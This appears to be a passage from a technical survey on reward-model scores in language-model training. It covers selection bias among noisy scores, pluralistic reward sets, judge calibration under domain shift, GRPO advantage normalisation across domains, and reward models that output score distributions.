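The objection holds if each score is a true posterior mean, the average true reward given everything the scorer can observe. Picking the highest score then introduces no bias, because each score already accounts for the chance that the response only looks good. A raw estimate doesn't. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the raw estimate for one response is 3. The posterior mean is $3/(1+0.5^2) = 2.4$ if the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only $3/(1+2^2) = 0.6$ if that standard deviation is 2.

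A single score is enough to choose between responses, but computing the right score requires knowing the size of the error. Training can teach a network to correct for some of this error on familiar prompts, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on unfamiliar ones.

A model can be accurate on average over past data and still be wrong about the option an optimiser picks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts the outcome of treatments numbered from 0 to 1. The model is calibrated on past treatments, which are spread evenly over that range, and its average error can be arbitrarily small. The optimiser picks treatment 1 because the model predicts the best outcome there, but the actual outcome is zero. Reward models face the same risk when a policy moves towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data.

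### Selection among noisy scores

Suppose a policy samples 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and each raw score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest score is too high by about $1.77s$ on average. This average error is $1.03s$ with 4 responses and $2.51s$ with 100.

Picking this winner does no harm, since all 16 responses are equally good, but using its score to compare domains does. If $s$ is 0.3 for chat and 1.5 for mathematics, best-of-16 appears to improve chat responses by 0.53 and mathematics answers by 2.65, although it improves neither. A developer who allocates samples by apparent gain would give most of them to mathematics, only because the scores there are less reliable. In training, GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference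 in scale but also gives pure noise as much influence as real differences in quality.

When the responses do differ, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma_{\text{m}}\,\kappa_N,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{m}}$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. If true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then $h^2$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_{\text{m}}$ is 1.41. The best of 16 responses then scores 2.50 above the average, while its true quality is 1.25 above. Selection still helps, but only half as much as it seems to.

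Acceptance thresholds can have worse effects. The same paper considers a single change that makes a system worse by an amount $e$, measured with noise of standard deviation $e$. About 16% of such changes look like improvements. If the developer accepts these, their measured effects are too high by about $1.53e$ on average, so they look like gains of about $0.53e$ when each is a loss of $e$.

If every response's score is equally noisy, true quality keeps rising as the number of samples grows, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors favour worse responses, which can happen when those responses have noisier scores. Suppose some responses to a prompt are in a familiar style and have an error of 0.5, while others are in an unfamiliar style, are worse by 1, and have an error of 2. With one response of each kind, the worse one scores higher 31% of the time. With eight of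 each, a worse one gets the top score about 82% of the time, because the scorer has more chances to overrate one badly.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a fall when best-of-N was used on prompts unlike the reward models' training data. As N increased from 1 to 405, a larger reward model gave lower scores to the responses selected by GRM, a reward model that also trains on generating text. Responses selected by other reward models didn't show the same fall, and the scores came from a model rather than from people. The experiment shows that stronger selection can make responses worse, but not how often this happens.

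### Decisions that need the spread

Even a risk-neutral system needs more than the mean if it can ask for help. For example, a system might face a pair with an expected margin of 0.2 and be able to consult an expert who knows the true margin. Consulting the expert only helps if it changes the choice. The expected gain is less than 0.001 if the margin's standard deviation is 0.1, but 1.10 if it is 3. The expected margin is the same in both cases, so a system with only a point estimate can't tell whether the gain justifies consulting the expert.

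Choosing which pairs to label raises the same problem. New labels help most where the uncertainty is epistemic, but a developer can't tell from a probability of 0.5 alone whether it is.

Risk-averse objectives use the spread of the reward estimate directly. One answer to a medical question might have an expected reward of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 3, and another 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a reward below 0 on this prompt means harmful advice, and the uncertainty is normally distributed, the first answer has a 23% chance of being harmful and the second less than 0.01%. Maximising expected reward selects the first answer, but a sufficiently risk-averse objective selects the second.

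### Reward functions that vote like annotators

Better estimates of the mean don't help when people want different things. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward that ranks the majority's choice first pushes the policy towards short answers for everyone. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose replacing the single reward function with a small set of them, in which each function votes for the response it scores higher. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights add up to 1, the share of the vote for response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

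$$\hat{p}(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $p^*$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. Only the order of the scores matters, so per-prompt offsets have no effect.

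Despite the name, this condition is stricter than the pairwise calibration that Thies and colleagues study. Two equally weighted functions that always rank the two responses in opposite orders give 0.5 on every pair. That is calibrated in the usual sense, but if 90% of annotators prefer one response, the squared error on that pair is 0.16.

A Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 60% preference for one response, but some patterns of votes don't fit any set of scores. For example, a third of annotators might rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that Bradley-Terry scores can match the votes only if the log-odds add up to zero around every such cycle. Here they add up to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers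 the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Three equally weighted reward functions, one for each ranking, match the votes exactly.

The main theoretical result is that the set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that some set of $O(1/\varepsilon)$ reward functions is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated, no matter how many annotators there are. A sampling argument shows why. If we pick $k$ annotators at random and use one reward function for each, their vote share on a pair differs from $p^*$ by an expected squared error of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are enough for an expected squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. However, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even with one prompt and the true vote shares for every pair of responses.

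Another theorem limits how much weight a calibrated set must give to outliers, which are functions that disagree with annotators much more often than the best single function. This guarantee is weak when annotators often disagree with each other. In MultiPref, the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with about 37% of votes. The theorem limits outliers to half the total weight only if they are defined as functions that disagree more than three times as often as this, which is impossible because it would be over 100% of votes.

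In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first learns to predict the observed vote shares, each later one learns from the remaining errors, and all the weights are readjusted after each addition. They trained eight functions, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on each of four datasets. Three use votes from people, and the fourth uses scores from ten models. A single function that casts one vote per pair has the lowest possible error when it always sides with the majority. Sets of two to four functions already had a lower error than this limit on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six. The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another, although less so on the smallest dataset, a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

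The comparison favours the single function by assuming that it matches the majority on every pair, but also restricts it to all-or-nothing votes. A Bradley-Terry model that gives 0.63 on a pair with a 63% majority has no error by this measure, but the comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model. The experiment therefore shows that several votes represent disagreement better than a single vote does, but not that they predict vote shares better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities.

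A developer can train a separate policy on each function and then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample from the policies in proportion to their weights. This works for differences in taste, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements in their two datasets to individual preferences. But they also found errors in the responses behind 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. If 30% of annotators miss a factual mistake, a perfectly calibrated set of functions gives 30% of its votes to the wrong answer.

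Matching the votes on pairs of responses also doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Each function still scores the responses to an unfamiliar prompt, so an even split among the functions could mean either that annotators would disagree or that none of the functions has learned anything relevant to the prompt.

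## Why calibration is lost when the domain changes

Calibration errors in different domains can cancel out. Suppose a learned verifier gives a score of 0.7 to 100 mathematics answers, of which 90 are right, and to 100 answers to yes/no questions, of which 50 are right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated across all 200 answers, but they are 0.2 too low for mathematics and 0.2 too high for yes/no questions.

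A correction that uses only the score cannot fix this, because it has to give all 200 answers the same new probability. Raising 0.7 to 0.9 would make the mathematics scores accurate but double the error on the yes/no questions. The best single value is still 0.7, with a Brier score of 0.21. Using 0.9 for one domain and 0.5 for the other lowers the Brier score to 0.17, but this requires knowing the domain and having labels from it.

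Overall calibration also depends on the mix of answers. If the next batch contains 40 mathematics answers and 160 yes/no answers, then 116 of the 200 are right, or 58%, and the same verifier is overconfident by 12 percentage points. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) warn of the same effect in LLM judges, several of which looked reasonably calibrated when results from eight domains were pooled.

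### Three ways a domain can change

In the example above, the mix of inputs changed, but each kind of answer was right as often as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it breaks calibration only if the score fails to reflect something about the input that affects whether the answer is right. If a score of 0.7 had meant a 70% chance of being right in both domains, it would have stayed accurate under any mix. The effect can be large. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a 2026 paper on calibration under covariate shift, a digit classifier had an ECE below 2% on images like its training data and about 16% on a different collection of digits.

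The standard repair for covariate shift is importance weighting. It gives each labelled example from the old domain, called the source, a weight equal to how much more common that kind of input is in the new domain, called the target:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

Mathematics answers fell from 50% of the batch to 20%, so they get a weight of 0.4. Yes/no answers rose from 50% to 80%, so they get a weight of 1.6. The weighted share of right answers in the old data is then $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.58$, which matches the share in the new batch and requires no new labels.

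Label shift is a change in the base rate of correct answers, while right answers look the way right answers did before and wrong ones look the way wrong ones did. A verifier might learn from a dataset where half the answers are correct, and then score answers to harder questions, of which a fifth are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) corrects for such a change by shifting the log-odds. With $\pi$ for the base rate and $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

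$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{target}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{source}}).$$

A score of 0.8 on the old questions needs to be adjusted to 0.5 on the harder ones. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged and keeps higher scores above it. The offset $b$ in Platt scaling can, but an offset fitted on the source domain reflects that domain's base rate wherever a developer uses it.

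A changed base rate may explain much of the failure in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests a small classifier that estimates whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 in its own domain and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, it was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the benchmark itself. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold gave nearly every case the same label and the new threshold gave nearly every case the opposite label. The recovery to 87% is therefore little evidence that the classifier could distinguish the cases.

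In the third case, conditional shift, the relation between the input and correctness changes. One team might count a program as correct if it runs on the examples in the question, while another requires it to pass hidden tests with unusual inputs. The same programs, all scored 0.8, could be correct 80% of the time by the first team's standard and 45% by the second's. Reweighting the first team's examples or adjusting for the base rate doesn't recover the new relation, so the second team needs its own labels.

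A correction can do harm in a new domain if the relation it was fitted to doesn't hold there. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted one correction to the probabilities that language models assign to their own answers. It worked well on data similar to the calibration data, but on a different mathematics dataset the corrected probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones.

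Real changes of domain can combine all three, and the damage can depend on the direction of the change. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) sets a threshold for accepting the opening steps of a solution, aiming for a 5% risk of letting an error through. The risk was 14.8% when a threshold set on arithmetic was applied to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 5.1% when a threshold set on GSM8K was applied to arithmetic.

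### Moving a correction from one task to another

Afrin and Shihab measured how often a correction still works after the domain changes. An LLM judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gave a number between 0 and 1. They fitted a correction to the judge's numbers in a source domain, applied it in a target domain and compared the corrected numbers with the correct labels there. They counted each combination of judge, source, target and set of answers as one transfer.

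The eight domains cover school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, two kinds of yes/no question, summaries, Python programs, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. They form 56 ordered pairs of source and target, so eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters give 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56, and a second set of candidate answers, scored by the original eight judges, adds another 448. The total is 1,176 transfers with 13 judges.

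Most of the corrections tried are strictly increasing functions of the score, so within each domain they leave the ranking of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A developer who finds that a judge still ranks answers well in a new domain does not know from this whether its corrected probabilities are accurate there.

Another tempting check is the accuracy gap. If 80% of the answers were right in the source and 78% are right in the target, the correction might seem safe. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the shares of right answers in the source and target, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ the average corrected scores. The calibration error in the target, $\text{CE}_t$, is the average absolute difference between a corrected score and the share of answers with that score that are right. An average of absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute value of the average difference, so

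$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \mu_t| \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s| - |\pi_s - \mu_s|.$$

For example, suppose accuracy and the average corrected score are both 0.80 in the source. If accuracy falls to 0.50 in the target but the average score falls only to 0.75, the calibration error there is at least $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$. If the average score also falls to 0.50, the bound is zero, because a large gap in accuracy is a problem only to the extent that the average score doesn't fall with it.

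A small accuracy gap between the source and target domains does not guarantee that a judge stays calibrated. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that scores half the answers 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and is calibrated in the source. In one target domain, answers with these scores are again right 1/4 and 3/4 of the time. In another, answers that score 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time, and answers that score 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. Half of all answers are right in all three domains, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 1/2 in the second.

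Even computing the accuracy gap requires labels from the target domain, and no method can guarantee a repair without them. If every answer in the target domain looks the same and gets the same score, the unlabelled data are identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are right. Any method therefore returns the same probability $q$ in both cases. Its errors are $|q - 1/4|$ and $|q - 3/4|$, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more for any $q$. Methods that work without target labels have to assume something about how the domains differ, such as pure covariate shift or pure label shift.

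### What the corrections gained

The judges' raw scores needed correcting, since their average Brier score on the 448 main transfers was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 0.5. Afrin and Shihab define the harm rate as the share of transfers in which correction worsens the Brier score on the target's test questions.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
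|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with a label-shift adjustment | 24 from the source | +0.023 | 0.49 |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the target | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 0.09 |
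| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 0.12 |

The paper's abstract compares a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on source data. This comparison changes both the method and the data. With Platt scaling, switching to target labels cuts the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. With temperature scaling, the switch cuts it only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the 95% intervals, 0.02 to 0.26 and 0.00 to 0.24, overlap almost completely.

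Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because of its offset. If 23 of the 24 source answers are right, the best fit gives nearly every answer a probability close to 0.96, which is far too high in a domain where a third are right. The slope fell almost to zero in a fifth of the source fits, so the corrected score hardly depended on the judge's original score. Temperature scaling has no offset, and for an overconfident judge it moves every score towards 0.5, which helps in most domains.

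Moving scores towards 0.5 made these judges at best slightly better than always answering 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best average improvement, 0.171, lowers their Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243. With a temperature from the source domain, the Brier score is about 0.267, worse than always answering 0.5. The corrections removed false confidence, but the judges' scores still contained little information about which answers were right, with an average AUROC of 0.61.

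Platt scaling from another domain does more harm to stronger judges. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a better raw Brier score (0.299), and Platt scaling from another domain worsened it by 0.018 on average, with a harm rate of 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling from another domain raised its score to 0.284, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.180 and never did harm. The Claude result comes from a single judge, so the pattern is only suggestive.

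The accuracy gap only weakly predicted the change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 on the second set of candidate answers. A positive correlation means that larger gaps went with less benefit. Computing the gap from labels that also entered the outcome would have inflated the first correlation from 0.25 to 0.44. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of the corrected error on both sets of answers.

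Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a formal test that rejects a correction when the bound shows that its error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The test has to allow for sampling error in every average, and with 16 labels per domain that allowance is about 0.44. The bound subtracts it six times, so the test can never reject anything. Even with 1,024 labels per domain, in simulated data, it rejected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded a tolerance of 0.10. A developer with 16 labels would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

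### Why importance weighting changed nothing

Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling gave identical results in the table, although importance weighting is provably correct under covariate shift. To rule out a faulty implementation, the researchers built artificial shifts from the judges' records. When they strongly changed the mix of inputs and nothing else, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as weighting with the true ratios. Nothing they tried helped when the relation between score and correctness changed.

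Weighting could not help on the real domains because it requires every kind of input in the target to also occur in the source, even if rarely. A simple classifier based on the words in the questions could tell source from target almost perfectly, so the source contained no examples that resembled the target. After the usual clipping of extreme values, all the weights were nearly equal. A richer representation of the questions might reveal some overlap, for example between two kinds of yes/no question, but the study didn't test one.

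The label-shift adjustment, which estimates the target domain's base rate from unlabelled scores, improved the Brier score on artificial data where only the base rate had changed. On the real transfers it worsened the Brier score on average, so these domains don't differ only in their base rates either.

### How far the results reach

Each domain has only 40 questions, 24 of which are used for testing when it is the target, so results for a single transfer are very noisy. The intervals are wide because the 448 main transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. Most of the judges are small, as are the two models that wrote the answers, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Results could be quite different for the leading models of 2026.

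For summaries and misconception questions, the labels marking answers as correct are approximate. A rule compares the words in the answer with those in a reference, and a small language model labels the borderline cases, which make up 65% of the summaries. Without these two domains, the gap correlation is 0.29, so they don't account for that result.

The wording of the prompt is another reason for caution. The judge has to give a number "representing how correct the model answer is", which could reasonably mean a grade. A half-right answer might correctly be graded 0.5 and still count as wrong every time. So some of the raw miscalibration may come from reading grades as probabilities, which is a separate problem from the overconfidence that judges show within one benchmark.

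A better Brier score also didn't lead to better decisions. In one test, the system accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed many scores below the threshold, cutting the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. A team that recalibrates a judge has to recheck its thresholds.

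Calibration can survive some changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using a judge's probabilities as the reward, and checked those probabilities against an answer key on all 25,600 responses sampled in training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, even though the policy's answers kept changing and none of them had been used to calibrate the judge. This is good evidence that calibration need not decay as soon as training starts. But the answers changed because the policy was developing, which is different from applying a score calibrated on mathematics to summaries, and an average difference is only a lower bound on the calibration error.

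### Several domains in one objective

A developer who trains one model on several domains at once has to put their rewards into a single objective. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write it as

$$\max_\theta \sum_{d} \alpha_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_d(x,y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\alpha_d$ is the share of prompts from domain $d$ and $R_d$ is that domain's reward. In mathematics, $R_d$ can be an exact check that gives 0 or 1. In code it can be a pass rate, the fraction of unit tests that a program passes, and in tool use or safety a success score. The sum treats 0.9 as equally good everywhere. But a program that passes nine of ten tests is wrong, while an answer with a calibrated 0.9 from a learned verifier is probably right.

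When reward signals are combined, differences in their numerical range cause problems even before differences in their meaning do. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines 0-or-1 checks with a reward model's unbounded scores, and points out that the component with the larger range dominates a plain sum, even if the one with the smaller range is more important.

GRPO's normalisation removes differences in range within each prompt. In symbols, response $i$ gets the advantage

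$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training makes a response more or less likely. For exact checks of (0, 1, 0, 1), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, 1, −1, 1). For learned scores of (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51), the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation 0.005, and the advantages are again (−1, 1, −1, 1).

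Equalising the scale is useful because the exact checks would otherwise have a hundred times as much influence as the learned scores. But if the learned scores are calibrated probabilities of being correct, the policy now learns as much from a choice between 50% and 51% as from a proven difference between right and wrong. Linear recalibration of the reward has no effect on training, because constant factors and offsets cancel. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains. In that case, a correction that keeps the rewards in the same order has no effect either, even if it is nonlinear.

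For exact checks, the size of the advantage depends on how many responses pass. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes it in terms of the pass rate $p$, which gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If four of eight responses pass, each passing response gets an advantage of 1. If only one passes, it gets 2.65. The larger advantage makes sense if the checker is perfect, because a rare success is worth learning from. But if the only response to pass on a hard prompt is a wrong answer, it also gets 2.65, which is more than a correct answer gets on an easier prompt.

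Normalisation can also shift influence from exact checks to learned scores. When all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. In a domain with exact checks and a pass rate of 10%, this happens on 43% of prompts. Learned scores almost never tie, so almost every prompt in their domain contributes, including those where the differences are only noise.

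### Alternatives to dividing by the group's spread

Several methods change or remove the denominator. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes two of them. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, and EMA-GRPO divides by a running estimate of the spread for the whole task. The two groups of rewards above show the difference, if we assume a typical spread of 0.5 for the exact checks and 0.1 for the learned scores.

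| Denominator | Advantages for (0, 1, 0, 1) | Advantages for (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within the group | ±1 | ±1 |
| None | ±0.5 | ±0.005 |
| Typical spread of the task | ±1 | ±0.05 |

Dividing by the task's typical spread makes domains comparable and still treats a difference of 0.01 as small for its domain. It doesn't make the scores accurate, since a reward model that gives confident but wrong scores in mathematics keeps its full influence. The same paper argues that all such rescalings are linear and so leave heavy tails and sudden jumps in the rewards unchanged. It proposes mapping each reward by its rank onto a fixed distribution instead. This controls extreme values but keeps only the order of the scores, so the distances between them no longer carry information about confidence.

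Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. With standard GRPO, the model used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it averaged 0% over five runs, although accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

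When each response has several rewards, it also matters whether they are normalised before or after they are added. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same total. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format might both total 1, and would then get the same advantage. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, raised correct formatting to 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

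### What multi-domain methods changed in 2026

Training on mixed domains can lower performance. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety together, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The mixed model averaged 52.7 points, compared with 55.5 for models trained on one domain each. Poorly matched rewards could have contributed to this loss, but so could interference between the updates, and the two problems have different remedies.

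Their method, MCPO, addresses interference. It cuts each response into segments at points where the policy's uncertainty about how to continue was high, then computes each segment's gradient, which gives the direction that training on the segment moves the parameters. A small step for one segment also helps another if their gradients point in similar directions, and hurts it if they point in opposite directions. MCPO adds terms to the loss that favour the helpful pairs over the harmful ones, both within and across domains.

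On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average from 52.7 to 56.6 with DAPO and from 51.4 to 55.1 with GRPO. The best competing multi-domain method reached 53.4. Yu and colleagues emphasise the DAPO version's lead of 3.2 points, but the GRPO version leads by only 1.7, with standard deviations of about 1.1 across three training runs. Models trained only on tool use were still slightly better at tool use. None of these gains comes from calibrating rewards, since MCPO normalises rewards within each prompt, as GRPO does.

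*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) addresses both problems. It trains the policy on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, so no batch mixes rewards from different domains. To protect what the policy learned earlier, it compares each later update with the parameter changes from previous stages, then strengthens by 20% the parts that agree with those changes and reduces by 80% the parts that oppose them.

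Chat lacks the automatic checks available for instruction following and mathematics, so a reward model scores the responses. It first uses only the prompt to choose whether to judge the responses as a whole or against a list of requirements. It then writes the criteria and uses them to score every response to that prompt from 0 to 1. This makes scores for the same prompt more comparable, but it doesn't ensure that 0.8 for a short story represents the same quality as 0.8 for a travel plan.

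CARE-RL averaged 47.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 50.7 on Qwen3-4B, 1.0 and 0.9 points above the best baseline. Simple mixing with advantages normalised for each domain averaged 44.2 and 47.8 on the same models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their reward model with direct scoring by an 8-billion-parameter model, the average on Qwen3-4B dropped from 50.7 to 49.5, and the chat score from 46.9 to 43.5. Better rewards account for part of the gain. On questions from RewardBench 2, the reward model was right 83% of the time and direct scoring 65%, but these figures measure discrimination, and the paper reports no calibration error. The main results also appear to rest on a single training seed, so a one-point lead could be due to chance.

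### Drifting score ranges in video reward models

The problem of scale is easier to see in reward models for generated video, because people's ratings of the same videos from 1 to 5 provide a fixed reference. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scalar drift" for both scores that cluster in a narrow range and a scale that shifts when the wording or order of the inputs changes.

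The researchers compared six existing models on one set of videos. VideoReward and the first version of VideoScore placed most videos near the bottom of the range, while VisionReward and VideoScore2 placed many near the top. UnifiedReward's scores formed a few narrow peaks. Only Q-Scorer spread its scores broadly, and even its distribution differed from the human one. The models use different scales, which the researchers stretched to 1 to 5 for display. The comparison therefore shows where each model's scores fall within its own range, but does not show which model is most accurate. A rule such as "keep every video above 4" would keep very different numbers of videos depending on the model.

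The error also varies with the quality being rated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads video, scored videos 0.77 points too high on average when given written criteria. It scored pacing 1.68 points too high and rhythm 0.23 points too low. Each figure comes from only 15 videos, but the errors differ enough that subtracting one constant would leave most of the scores wrong.

Written criteria can improve a model's ranking of videos while moving its average score further from the human average. With them, the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but its scores went from 0.40 too low on average to 0.58 too low. RewardVerse therefore also trains the scorer, using a loss that compares the difference between two videos' scores with the difference between their human ratings. Together with learned criteria, this reduced the average error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B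 from 0.61 to 0.16 points and raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.51. The error shrank for 10 of the 16 qualities.

GRPO's normalisation makes drift less damaging than it would be with fixed thresholds, but no normalisation can separate exact ties. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its scores as text, without criteria, it gave the two videos different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs. Tang and colleagues then weighted each rating from 1 to 5 by the probability the model assigned to it and used the average as the score, which separated 239 of the 240 pairs. The model already had this distribution over ratings when it wrote its scores as text, and averaging still reduces it to one number.

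## Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can output its whole distribution over scores, so that any averaging is done by the system that uses the scores. The designs differ mainly in what the spread describes, which is how ratings vary between annotators (aleatoric uncertainty) in some and how much several scorers trained on the same data disagree (epistemic uncertainty) in others.

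| Design | Addition to the network | Training data | Output | Intended uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal probabilities | None | Comparisons, sometimes with quality labels | A probability for each rating from 1 to 9 | Mainly aleatoric |
| Quantile head | One output per quantile | Ratings | Percentiles of the reward | Aleatoric |
| Mean-and-variance head | A second output for the spread | Ratings or comparisons | A normal distribution | Aleatoric |
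| Ensemble | Several heads, adapters or whole models | Ratings or comparisons | One score per member | Epistemic |
| Dropout at inference | Random masking of features | Comparisons | One score per mask | Epistemic |
| Bayesian linear head | A covariance matrix for the last layer's weights | Comparisons | A mean and a standard deviation | Epistemic |

### Probabilities over ordinal ratings

A language model can output a distribution over ratings without any new parts. OPRM, the ordinal probabilistic reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, takes the probability of each digit as the next token, and rescales the nine probabilities to add up to 1. To produce a single reward, OPRM averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most probable rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%,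 mainly because it produced many ties.

OPRM can learn from ordinary comparisons. If $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ are the probabilities that the two responses deserve rating $s$, the probability that response 1 wins is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_1(s) \sum_{t<s} p_2(t),$$

and the loss is $-\log$ of this probability for the preferred response. For example, a response with probability 0.6 on rating 8 and 0.4 on rating 4 beats a certain 6 with probability 0.6. On a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss cost 1.1% to 2.1% across four benchmarks.

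The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement between annotators. But comparisons alone do not determine the distribution's shape. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response 1. Response 2 might always score 5, while response 1 scores 9 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. Or response 1 might always score 5, while response 2 scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. Both cases fit the labels and give the same loss, so the labels do not determine which response's score varies.

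Ties cause a further distortion because the formula counts only strict wins. If the model assigns two equally good poems a score of 7 with probability 1, each beats the other with probability 0 and the loss is infinite. Training therefore discourages the model from giving equally good responses identical narrow distributions, even when those distributions are correct.

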